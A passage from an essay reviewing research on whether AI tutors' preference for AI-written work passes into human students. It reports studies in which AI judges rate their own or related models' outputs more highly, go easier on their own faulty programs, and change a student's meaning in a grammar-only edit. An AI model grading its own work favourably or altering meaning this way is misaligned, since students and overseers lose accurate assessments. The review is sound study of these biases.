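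A strict grader can also have self-preference bias. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It evidently marked other models' answers down by even more. A student who saw only an AI tutor's scores for its own work might wrongly conclude that the tutor underrates itself.

Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher, on average, than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues decline to separate family preference from self-preference. But if a judge had favored only its own answer, including its sibling model's answer would have cut the average roughly in half, to about 0.6. An average of 1.27 implies that the sibling's answer also gained about 1.2 positions, assuming that both averages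 weight the answers equally. On these questions, then, a judge seems to have favored its sibling's answers almost as much as its own.

In the same study's simulated doctor-patient consultations, the models' preference for their own work was only about half as strong, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. This is mildly reassuring about tutors, which also work through conversation. But all eight judges were AI models, and any preference they shared equally would cancel out. Physicians had not yet finished reviewing the answers.

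Pombal and colleagues also found family preference when judges applied firm standards, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an answer follows a simple instruction like avoiding commas. Judges were more lenient toward failures by related models than by unrelated ones. A precise standard evidently doesn't remove the preference if an AI judge still has to apply it.

### Why judges might favor AI text

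The explanations for these preferences differ in what they predict for a student who writes like an AI without being one.

| Explanation | What the judge responds to | Would a student gain by writing like an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Signs that the judge itself wrote the text | Only if the judge mistakes her text for its own |
| Familiarity | Wording that the judge finds easy to predict | Yes, most of all if she writes like the tutor |
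| Style | Features such as length, lists and polish | Yes, whichever model she resembles |
| Label | A statement of who wrote the text | No |
| Agreement | Conclusions that the judge would have reached | No, unless she also reaches them |

Panickssery and colleagues found a correlation between a model recognizing its own text and preferring it, which gives some support to the idea that recognition explains self-preference. But recognition can't explain why Meta's and Mistral's models so strongly preferred GPT-4's product listings, unless they recognized AI writing in general.

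Xu and colleagues tried two remedies that they describe as aimed at recognition. In one, they told the judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the resume, and to focus on the quality of the content. This cut Llama's preference for its own text over human text from 79 to 30 points, but GPT-4o's only from 82 to 61 and DeepSeek's from 72 to 60. The instruction might have worked by making the judges pay less attention to style, so even Llama's large drop doesn't show that recognition caused the preference.

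The other remedy was a majority vote between the judge and two very small models with weak preferences. This lowered the gap to between 23 and 30 points, but much of the improvement may have come from adding noise. If a judge picks its own text with probability p and the other two voters choose at random, the majority picks that text with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, and the gap falls by exactly half. For GPT-4o that would leave a gap of 41 points, compared with the 30 that Xu and colleagues measured.

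A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper by Panickssery and colleagues offers the agreement explanation, which doesn't require a judge to recognize its own output. To assess an answer, a judge must in effect answer the question again and compare. Two copies of one model will tend to give the same answer, so the judge will tend to mark its copy's answer correct. This fits models' leniency toward their own faulty programs, and it would extend to related models that make similar mistakes. It doesn't fit the product experiment, because the two listings contained no competing conclusions for the judge to agree with.

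### Familiar wording and style

Familiarity is easier to measure than most of these ideas. A language model assigns a probability to each next word (strictly, to each *token*, which may be only part of a word). *Perplexity* summarizes how surprising a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i, given the words before it. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. If a three-word text gets the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

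A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Text from models with similar training should also be fairly predictable to it, and human writing less so. Ansari and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues (2025), who found that AI judges tended to rate low-perplexity answers more highly than human raters did. A judge with this tendency could favor its own text without recognizing it as its own.

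If familiarity were all that mattered, judges should rank their own text highest, followed by text from related models, other models and finally people. The medical rankings roughly fit the first part of that order, and the resume results roughly fit the last. But GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries over its own doesn't fit, and neither does Mixtral's strong preference for GPT-4's listings. Those texts may have been unusually predictable even to unrelated models. Testing this would require measuring each judge's perplexity on each text.

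Style could explain these exceptions more easily, because the judges might all favor the same features and one model might produce more of them. Length is the best documented of these features. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 positions, even among answers to the same question and after accounting for the author. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues describe work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which some judges still gave long clinical responses high scores after the researchers paired those responses with unrelated questions. Format matters too. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a preprint in which turning an answer into a comprehensive list often changed GPT-4o's verdict.

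Length can't be the main reason for the preference for AI resumes or abstracts, because both experiments kept it roughly equal, but other features of style could be. Pombal and colleagues found that on a set of medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy. Ansari and colleagues removed the grading criteria to test whether their judges were just following them, and the bias was almost unchanged at 1.26 positions.

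The experiment by Chae and colleagues comes closest to removing style altogether. Judges rated models' selections from a fixed list of sentences and showed no self-preference, even though a simple statistical classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This counts against the idea that any recoverable trace of authorship is enough to cause self-preference. It doesn't separate style from familiarity, because fixed sentences remove a model's characteristic wording along with its style, and the judges may not have been able to detect the pattern that the classifier found.

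### Labels and character

The label "your own selection" raised judges' scores in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, but labels can't have caused the preferences in the blind experiments.

In the medical study, by contrast, showing the judges the names of the models slightly weakened their bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The two findings may be compatible. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, whereas "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. The judges in the medical study also had eight answers to compare, while those in the label study rated one selection at a time. Either way, hiding names is a weak safeguard, since most of the bias was present without them.

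AI judges may favor human work when they are told that a person wrote it. Chae and colleagues summarize a study by Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) in which judges most favored work labeled as an expert's, followed by work labeled as human, as a language model's and as unknown. A model could therefore appear to value human work when it knows the author is human, but still prefer AI prose in a blind comparison. Asking a tutor whether it values human work, or testing it only with labeled work, could easily miss the bias.

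Developers now also train models to have a particular character, a set of dispositions and values, which might shape their taste. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, gave the same stories to judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave, but judges only slightly favored stories by models with their own character or from their own family. Being from the same family as a story's author also didn't help a judge recognize the author's character. A tutor's character might therefore affect what it teaches a student to admire without adding much to its preference for AI authors.

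### A student who writes like an AI

Of the explanations, only familiarity and style imply that a human student would gain by writing like an AI. They also best fit the preference for AI over human text. The evidence closest to this case comes from another experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which each model revised the person's own summary instead of writing a new one from the rest of the resume. The model had to improve the clarity and wording while preserving the candidate's experience and qualifications.

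Most judges still favored the version they had revised. The preference was generally weaker than for summaries written from scratch, but for some models the gap remained above 90 points. Part of this preference is probably deserved, because a revision meant to make a text clearer may well do so. Still, the candidates' qualifications were the same, and the judges almost always preferred the candidate with the AI's wording.

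A tutor with the same leaning would give a trainee a better mark for a criticism of a safety argument after she had run it through a language model, even if the criticism was no sharper. Another trainee who made the same criticism in her own, rougher words would get a worse mark. Xu and colleagues tested text that models had revised, not text by people who had learned to imitate models, so it is an inference that imitation would also earn better marks. But a tutor that responds to familiar wording or polish could favour it whoever wrote it.

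## How a judge's preference could enter teaching

According to premise 2, a tutor judges constantly as it teaches, so its preference for AI work enters its lessons. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by comparing how a tutor treats unlabeled human and AI work of equal quality. However, there is evidence about separate parts of a tutor's job, and it is much better for some than for others.

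### Marking

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, came close to testing whether an AI grader gives the same ideas better marks when the style is more AI-typical. They wrote good answers to 60 questions in math, programming and essay writing, then made three rougher versions of each answer with the same content. Two models from 2024 graded every version from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or informal language. The essays lost points anyway:

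| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In programming, style made almost no difference. In math, the only statistically significant penalty was 0.4 points, which Qwen gave for non-native phrasing. This is probably because x = 4 is correct however the student words it, whereas a grader has to form an overall impression of an essay. But all the original answers were good, so the experiment doesn't show whether polished writing can hide a mistake in math. Jadhav and colleagues also underestimate how hard it is to turn an essay into slang without weakening its argument.

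Newer models also reward style. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The models matched the examiners' degree class for 35% to 63% of essays, depending on the university. They gave more credit than the examiners did for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. They also marked the best essays several points too low and weak ones several points too high.

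Some of this is a habit of giving middling marks, which favors no author. But a student whose best essay was unusual would still conclude from her marks that it was ordinary. A second opinion from another AI might not correct this, since the three models' marks were much closer to one another than to the examiners' marks.

Neither study compared student essays with AI essays. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that graders built on language models tend to rate GPT's text above human text. This doesn't establish a bias, because GPT's text may have been better.

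Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, compared human and automated scores for 2,000 essays that ten models wrote for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Trained raters, who didn't know that some of the essays came from AI, scored them from 0 to 6, as did e-rater, the GRE's automated scoring program. GPT-4o's essays averaged 4.67 from the raters and 5.32 from e-rater. The weakest model, an early Llama, got 1.82 from the raters and 4.04 from e-rater.

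E-rater's overrating of AI essays can't be self-preference, because e-rater isn't a language model and wrote none of the essays. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, gives a simpler explanation. In human essays, good grammar and clear organization usually accompany good reasoning, so a scoring program can use them as a proxy. AI essays can be well written and organized without being well reasoned. A language model that had learned the same association would also overrate AI essays, even if it didn't recognize or favor its own work. The direction of the bias depends on the grader, however. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023), some older types of scoring model rated human essays considerably higher than GPT's.

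The marking criteria may favor AI writing. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analyzed the scores that three Korean literature students gave to 24 AI essays and six school students' essays. The AI essays averaged 71.79 out of 100, and the school students' essays averaged 53.44. Nearly half of the gap came from two criteria, correct spelling and an appropriate register. The school students did better on original content and natural phrasing, though the raters agreed little on either. The sample is tiny, and the raters knew that some of the essays were AI-written. Still, a tutor that applied such criteria perfectly would reward AI-typical writing even if it had no bias of its own.

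### Comments on a student's answer

Tutors also choose what to say about a student's work. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, collected 90 answers in which programming students explained what a piece of code does. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, wrote a comment on each, and nine teaching assistants wrote 270 comments in total. Three of the researchers scored all the comments from 0 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

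The researchers gave o1's comments an average score of 8.50 and the assistants' 7.91, although two assistants did better than o1 and the best averaged 9.63. When o1 scored the comments, it exaggerated the average difference by rating its own higher than the researchers had and the assistants' lower. Different readings of the criteria may explain part of this, because the researchers had practiced applying them together and o1 hadn't.

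Students never see these scores, but the scores could affect them if a developer used them to train a tutor. Chen, Haldar and colleagues describe work by Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), who trained a small Llama model to tutor, using GPT-4o's ratings of teaching quality as part of the training signal. A tutor trained this way will tend to give the kinds of replies the judge rates highly. The judge's bias could therefore affect the teaching from the first lesson, even if the tutor never compared two pieces of work. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't test for a preference for AI writing.

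### Choosing model answers

In a hypothetical example, a tutor has two equally good answers to each of 20 exercises, one from a human and one from an AI, and shows the student one of them as a model answer. An unbiased tutor would show about 10 AI answers, while a tutor that picks the AI answer 70% of the time would show about 14. The biased tutor never tells the student anything false, and all 20 answers she sees are good, but they are a skewed sample of good work.

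She would have trouble noticing, because a tutor that chose by coin flip would show 14 or more AI answers about 6% of the time.

The effect of the skew depends on how the human and AI answers differ. Suppose 60% of the human answers and 20% of the AI answers include a statement of what evidence would prove them wrong. The fair tutor would show her about eight answers with such a statement (10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2), and the biased tutor about 6.4 (6 × 0.6 + 14 × 0.2). Even from the biased tutor, she would probably learn that including one is a good habit. If all 20 answers came from the AI, she would see only four with such a statement.

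That last case may be the most realistic, because AI tutors often write their own material. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI tutors received only light instructions, and each decided what to teach and wrote its own practice problems and answer keys. A tutor that writes all its own examples can show a student only AI work even if it doesn't prefer AI work. Removing the bias from its judgment wouldn't help, so someone would have to give it human examples to use.

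### Rewriting a draft

An AI tutor that rewrites a student's draft replaces some of her choices with its own. Self-preference would show up as changes that brought the draft closer to the model's usual writing without making it better. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models shift drafts in this way, although they didn't measure whether the changes improved the writing.

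The researchers used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to fixing only the grammar.

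The students made small revisions that went in many directions, while the models made larger ones that mostly went in the same direction, whichever model was used. On a measure of change in the mix of words, where 0 means no change, most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, the model that altered the essays' meaning least, averaged 0.476. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%, which made the essays less personal.

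Part of the evidence that meaning changed comes from software that places each essay on a map of meanings. This software probably overstates the change because it also reacts to wording. Some individual edits are clearer evidence. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku kept her conclusion but removed "perhaps" and reversed her reason, writing that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. Changing a word like "perhaps" in a safety argument can be a substantive error.

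Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. Those who had it write much of their essay were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those without access. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. The researchers assigned access at random, but each person decided how much to use the model, so people with no firm opinion may simply have relied on it more.

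The participants who used the model only for information or advice, or not at all, wrote essays much like those of the group without access. This suggests that a tutor can avoid most of the problem by commenting on a draft and letting the student rewrite it. Developers can build tutors that hold back in this way. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compares two AI tutors across 10,000 student submissions. The later one scored 99.65% for not giving answers away, compared with 93.95% for the earlier one, although its advice was somewhat harder to act on.

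Rewriting is a greater concern if the same tutor then marks the result. In the resume experiments by Xu and colleagues, most models preferred summaries they had revised over the person's originals. A student who accepted her tutor's edits could see her mark rise and conclude that the edits had improved her argument.

### Good questions and fair summaries

Much of a research education is learning which questions are worth asking. A tutor with self-preference would rate a question it had suggested above an equally good one from the student. Nobody seems to have tested this in teaching, but the experiment by Chae and colleagues comes close. Judges in that experiment gave research proposals higher marks for novelty when the proposals were labeled as the judges' own.

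There is better evidence that AI and human reviewers look for different things in research. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews from a major machine learning conference in 2026. Both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, and detection software had classified one as human-written and the other as AI-written. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to list clarity as a strength and 58% more likely to list a lack of it as a weakness. They also commented more on the relevance of the research. AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. AI reviews gave slightly higher scores on average, at 4.43 against 4.13.

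These differences aren't self-preference, and AI reviewers may be right to care more about reproducibility. But a student who learned from such reviews could start to rate projects highly for being easy to repeat and scale up, and pay less attention to whether they address important questions. GPT-4o sorted the reviews' comments into categories, so the comparison also depends on another AI's reading of them.

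When summarizing a dispute, a tutor that prefers AI work could give more space or stronger wording to the side whose papers a model helped write. There appears to be no direct test of this either. The closest evidence is the shift toward neutral essays on money and happiness, which points to a different problem. If one side of a dispute in alignment research had much stronger evidence, a carefully balanced summary could leave a student thinking the question was open, and she might trust the summary especially because it seemed fair.

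### Who is ready to advance

A biased tutor would recommend promotion sooner for students who write like an AI than for equally able students who don't. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* describes an AI safety fellowship that already uses language models in selection and places about 120 people with research mentors. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. A language model removed clearly unsuitable applicants, models then scored the others on set criteria, and mentors chose from those who remained.

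Detection software flagged at least one answer as AI-written in 37% of the applications it could check. Those applicants did slightly worse, contrary to what premise 2 would suggest. Applicants whose explanation of their research choices looked AI-written had an average AI-graded score of 1.47, compared with 1.69 for those whose explanation looked human. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the first group and 9.7% of the second.

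This is mild evidence against a strong preference for AI writing in this process, but it doesn't rule one out. The score depends mainly on research and technical skills, and people who let an AI write their application may have been weaker in both. Their scores could have been even lower without a bias in their favor. MATS notes that it can't separate the quality of the applications from a penalty for AI text.

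MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* also compared the model's advice with the mentors' choices. The model had advised advancing the applicant in 97.7% of the cases where a mentor later ranked that person. But it gave this advice so often that mentors ranked the applicant in only 3% of the cases where it did so, which means people made the real choice at that stage. The comparison includes only applicants who had reached the final stage, however. If the earlier AI-graded scores had excluded a talented person, no mentor could have ranked her.

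### What tutors do in trials

Test scores alone can't show whether a tutor has a preference of this kind. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes a trial with 839 Turkish high school students. On an exam without AI, students who had practiced with plain GPT-4 scored 0.19 standard deviations below those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used a version with tutoring instructions scored about the same as the group without AI. The tutor's instructions therefore matter, but these scores don't measure what it taught students to admire.

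In the UK trial of LearnLM, introduced earlier, the model drafted 3,617 messages to students who had made mistakes in math. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that human tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts with at most a couple of characters changed. The most common reason for changes was that the model kept asking questions after the student had lost patience. A later review of the edited messages found five factual errors. The model had little opportunity to favor AI work, because its instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

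Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied essay feedback in a US economics course with 354 students. A model suggested comments to teaching assistants, who could use, edit or ignore them. The model checked each essay against a detailed list from the instructors, such as whether the student had explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. Students who received this feedback wrote better revisions than students whose assistants worked without AI. The improvement would move an average student to about the 70th percentile, but the two groups did equally well on a later test. The list covered economic ideas, not prose, so the model had to judge whether an idea was present, which is much narrower than judging whether an essay is good.

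Both trials included human supervision, but supervisors may not catch every bias. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports on an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with deliberately wrong grades. They were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if it was labeled as coming from AI than from another teacher. If an AI marked unpolished writing too harshly, some supervisors would probably accept the mark.

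The tutors in *StudentBench* had much more freedom and no supervisor. After an hour of tutoring, their students improved about as much as students with human tutors, though the result was less certain for verbal questions than for math. The test came from former GRE question writers, and the tutors never saw it. A tutor can evidently choose its own lessons and still teach well by an outside standard. Northcutt and colleagues also found that tutors from the same developer taught in similar ways, for example in how often they asked students to explain their thinking. A student's idea of good teaching may therefore depend partly on which company built her tutor.

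### Teaching that leaves little room for preference

These trials support a serious objection to premise 2. Tutors do not judge constantly. A tutor that follows a fixed syllabus and marks answers with a key makes few judgments that a preference could affect. A tutor that explains how a method works isn't choosing between rival authors, so self-preference in the strict sense doesn't arise.

The objection is strongest when something other than a model applies the answer key. When software runs a student's program, the program either passes or fails, but a model that reads the program and decides whether it would pass can be somewhat lenient. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more lenient toward their own faulty programs when they recognized them, and a tutor can often tell from the conversation which code it wrote.

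Explanations also often include judgments. A tutor might say that a test compares the model's answers under two conditions, which a student can check, and then add that the test is convincing. The student may absorb that judgment about what counts as good work without noticing that it differs from the description.

The kinds of teaching therefore differ in how much room they leave for a preference for AI work:

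| Kind of teaching | Who or what sets the standard | Room for the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises with an answer key or software tests | The key or the tests | Almost none |
| Explaining an established method | Textbooks and published results | Little |
| Comments based on an expert's detailed criteria | The expert, although the tutor decides whether the student meets them | Some |
| Choosing or writing examples | The tutor, unless an expert supplies them | A lot |
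| Rewriting drafts | The tutor | A lot |
| Judging essays, research questions and safety arguments | The tutor | Most |

In alignment training, an AI tutor could teach a trainee to run an existing test for deception with little risk of passing on its own preferences, because she could compare her results with published ones. Whether the test really measures deception is the kind of open question that Africa expects to need human judgment for longest. The trainee would have no published answer to check against, and the tutor's opinion might be her only standard.

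## Whether people keep an AI's bias when they work alone

Premise 3 is that learners keep their teacher's standards when they work alone. *Bias inheritance* means repeating an AI system's systematic error after the system is gone. It differs from following bad advice that is still on the screen, although writers sometimes conflate the two. For example, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, state that AI "even transmits bias to humans". Their evidence comes from hiring experiments in which people worked alongside a biased model and mostly chose whichever racial group it favored, resisting only when the bias was extreme. Those people may have returned to their own judgment once the model was gone.

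### The tissue experiments

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used an invented medical task and kept testing people after taking the AI away. Participants saw tissue samples, represented by squares of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease called Lindsay Syndrome. A sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. Half the participants had the opposite rule, which makes no difference to the results. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

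The AI was fictitious too. It put the label "positive" or "negative" above each sample. Its labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which were negative but which the AI always labeled positive. Anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake, and people working without the AI rarely made it.

In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, ten of which were critical. The critical samples all came after the first ten, so students with the AI had some time to see it perform well. These students misclassified 2.21 of the critical samples on average, compared with 0.69 for students without the AI. Both groups made almost no errors on the other samples. Because the AI was present throughout, this experiment shows only that people follow a biased AI.

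The second experiment tested whether people inherit the AI's bias. Of 199 adults recruited online, 100 classified 60 samples with the AI and 99 did so without it. Both groups then classified 25 more samples alone, including five critical ones. In the third experiment, all 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, with ten critical samples in each half. About half started with the AI and the rest without it. The screens clearly showed whether the AI was on or off.

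The table gives the share of critical samples that each group got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second, AI and then alone | 35% (with AI) | 18% (alone) |
| Second, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third, AI and then alone | 37% (with AI) | 33% (alone) |
| Third, alone and then AI | 7% (alone) | 37% (with AI) |

People who had worked with the AI went on making its error without it. Dividing their extra errors after the AI was gone by their extra errors while it was there gives a rough measure of how much of the bias they kept. For the second experiment, this is (18 − 5) / (35 − 6), or about 45%. The third had no group that worked alone throughout, but if 7% is the normal error rate in both phases, the share is (33 − 7) / (37 − 7), or about 87%. Some of the difference may be chance. The AI's error also affected a quarter of the samples in the third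 experiment, compared with a sixth in the second, which may have made the pattern easier to learn.

Few participants were close to these averages. In the third experiment, the error rate after the AI was gone had a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some people made the error most of the time while others made it rarely or never.

People who did the task alone first were no better at resisting the AI's error later, though Vicente and Matute had expected them to be. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was turned on, the same rate as for people who had started with it. Many of them deferred to a label that contradicted what they saw, even though they had just shown that they could classify these samples correctly. A trainee who does some independent work before her first session with a tutor may therefore get little protection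 from it. But this group finished the experiment with the AI on, so nobody knows whether they would have kept the error afterwards. Their earlier practice might have helped them recover faster.

Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough to protect people from its bias either. In the second experiment, 58% of the people with the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the third, about 81% of participants did. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on warnings.

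### A moved threshold

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors people made when working alone. Participants may have stopped looking closely at the samples while they had the AI, and then needed time to start paying attention again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI.

The evidence suggests that people had learned a new rule, at least in the third experiment. If they were only readjusting, their errors should have fallen as they worked through the second phase, but the errors didn't fall significantly. The unassisted phases also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the task's rule doesn't cover and the AI had never labeled. People who had worked with the AI still tended to classify these samples in the direction of its error. In the second experiment, they did so for an average of 2.91 of the five, compared with 2.15 for people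 who had never had the AI. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

The rule participants learned may well have been a lower threshold for calling a sample positive, since all the AI's labels fit a threshold somewhere between 30% and 40% dark cells. A person who adopted that threshold would misclassify the critical samples, get the others right, and call an evenly split sample positive. She might reasonably have decided that the instructions were a simplification and that the AI's labels reflected the real boundary. This is an inference from the design, because the researchers didn't ask participants what rule they were using.

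An AI tutor that prefers AI work could teach a student a similar bias. If it accepted arguments of a certain kind slightly too readily, she might learn to accept them just as readily, even if the tutor never persuaded her that bad safety arguments are good.

The tissue experiments have two limits as evidence about tutors. The AI gave labels without explanations, and a tutor's explanations might make its standard more convincing or expose the flaw in it. Although Vicente and Matute write about influence "in the long term", participants worked alone directly after working with the AI, and nobody checked whether they still made the error the next day.

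### Learning from a biased partner

People can also pick up a bias from an AI when they have to answer before seeing the AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was sadder or happier on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sadder" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, labeling 65% of new sets sadder.

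The classifier did this because the answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't predict a person's answer, the classifier can raise its accuracy by choosing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sadder", and it labeled every set "sadder".

Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with this classifier. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Working alone, they had said "sadder" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, they said it in 56.3% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that set. This shift of 0.84 standard deviations is large for a psychology experiment. The rate rose from 50.7% in the first 50 sets with the classifier to 61.4% in the last 50.

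People who worked with human partners showed no such drift, partly because those partners were less biased than the classifier. People's beliefs about their partner also mattered. When the researchers presented the classifier as a person, the rate of "sadder" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented the human partners' answers as an AI's, the rate rose to 54.6%, although similar answers had caused no detectable drift when labeled correctly.

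In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm always gave estimates that were too high, by 25 points on average. After 30 rounds with it, people's own estimates had shifted upward by about 2 points. In a longer version with only this algorithm, their estimates were about 5 points too high. People had taken on between 8% and 20% of the algorithm's error, much less than the tissue participants who went along with the AI on a whole category of samples. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgments by a similar amount, so this kind of learning can also help. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures the two had influenced them equally. A student may therefore misjudge how her tutor has affected her.

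Both tasks show that people learn an AI's bias, but they don't quite show that people keep it when they work alone, because the AI kept giving answers between rounds. In a third experiment, participants made their final choices without the AI. They first looked at photos of six people, each with a different combination of race and gender, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. When they repeated the first task, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. The share didn't rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead.

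Participants saw only a skewed set of Stable Diffusion images, three at a time for a second and a half, with no verdicts or arguments. A tutor that mostly shows AI-written model answers would also give its student a skewed set of examples, and she would study them for much longer. But the shift in the study was only about 6 points, and Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long such effects last.

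### Forecasters and voters

The evidence against premise 3 comes from people who used AI, or could have, in ordinary life. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI biases on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The three models made very similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.77. Forecasters who consulted any of them should therefore have been biased in roughly the same direction.

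Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each one, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after February 1, 2023, using the equation

change in forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (AI forecast − old forecast)

People and models both tend to get closer to the truth, which can look like influence, so the β₁ term accounts for this. β₂ measures any further pull toward the AI's forecast. It was 0.023, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the crowd had said 40% and the AI 60%, a pull of that size would move the crowd by less than half a percentage point. The upper end of the uncertainty range, 0.073, would move it by about 1.5 points.

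This is a weak test of whether people inherit an AI's bias. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. At the start of February 2023, ChatGPT had been available for just two months, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't come out until 2024. Spiro also had no record of who used AI. The crowd forecast is a kind of median, so it would hardly move if a minority of people copied a chatbot. These forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, since their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the models.

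Spiro also found that the crowd already had the models' biases before ChatGPT's launch. On technology questions, for example, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Across five subject areas, the correlation between human and AI bias was 0.87. The resemblance disappeared for questions that closed after the launch, though with so few areas and questions this could easily be chance. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share many of their biases with people who have never used them. If an AI tutor's former students share its biases, some of them may have had those biases before they used it. Vicente and Matute could rule this out because they had a comparison group without the AI.

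Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied much longer exposure. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

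The small effect is good news about ordinary chatbot use, but it may be weak evidence about teaching. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to bring up one policy, which many people may rarely have done. A tutor in alignment research brings up its subject in every lesson and states its views openly. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments exaggerate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly contrasts AI's strong results in persuasion studies with the lack of evidence that it persuades people outside them. A student on a course is closer to a participant in one of these studies, because she has agreed to pay attention to what the AI tells her.

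The effect of an open conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political opinions in the UK and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would remain, though a tutor can repeat the lesson.

### What might reconcile the results

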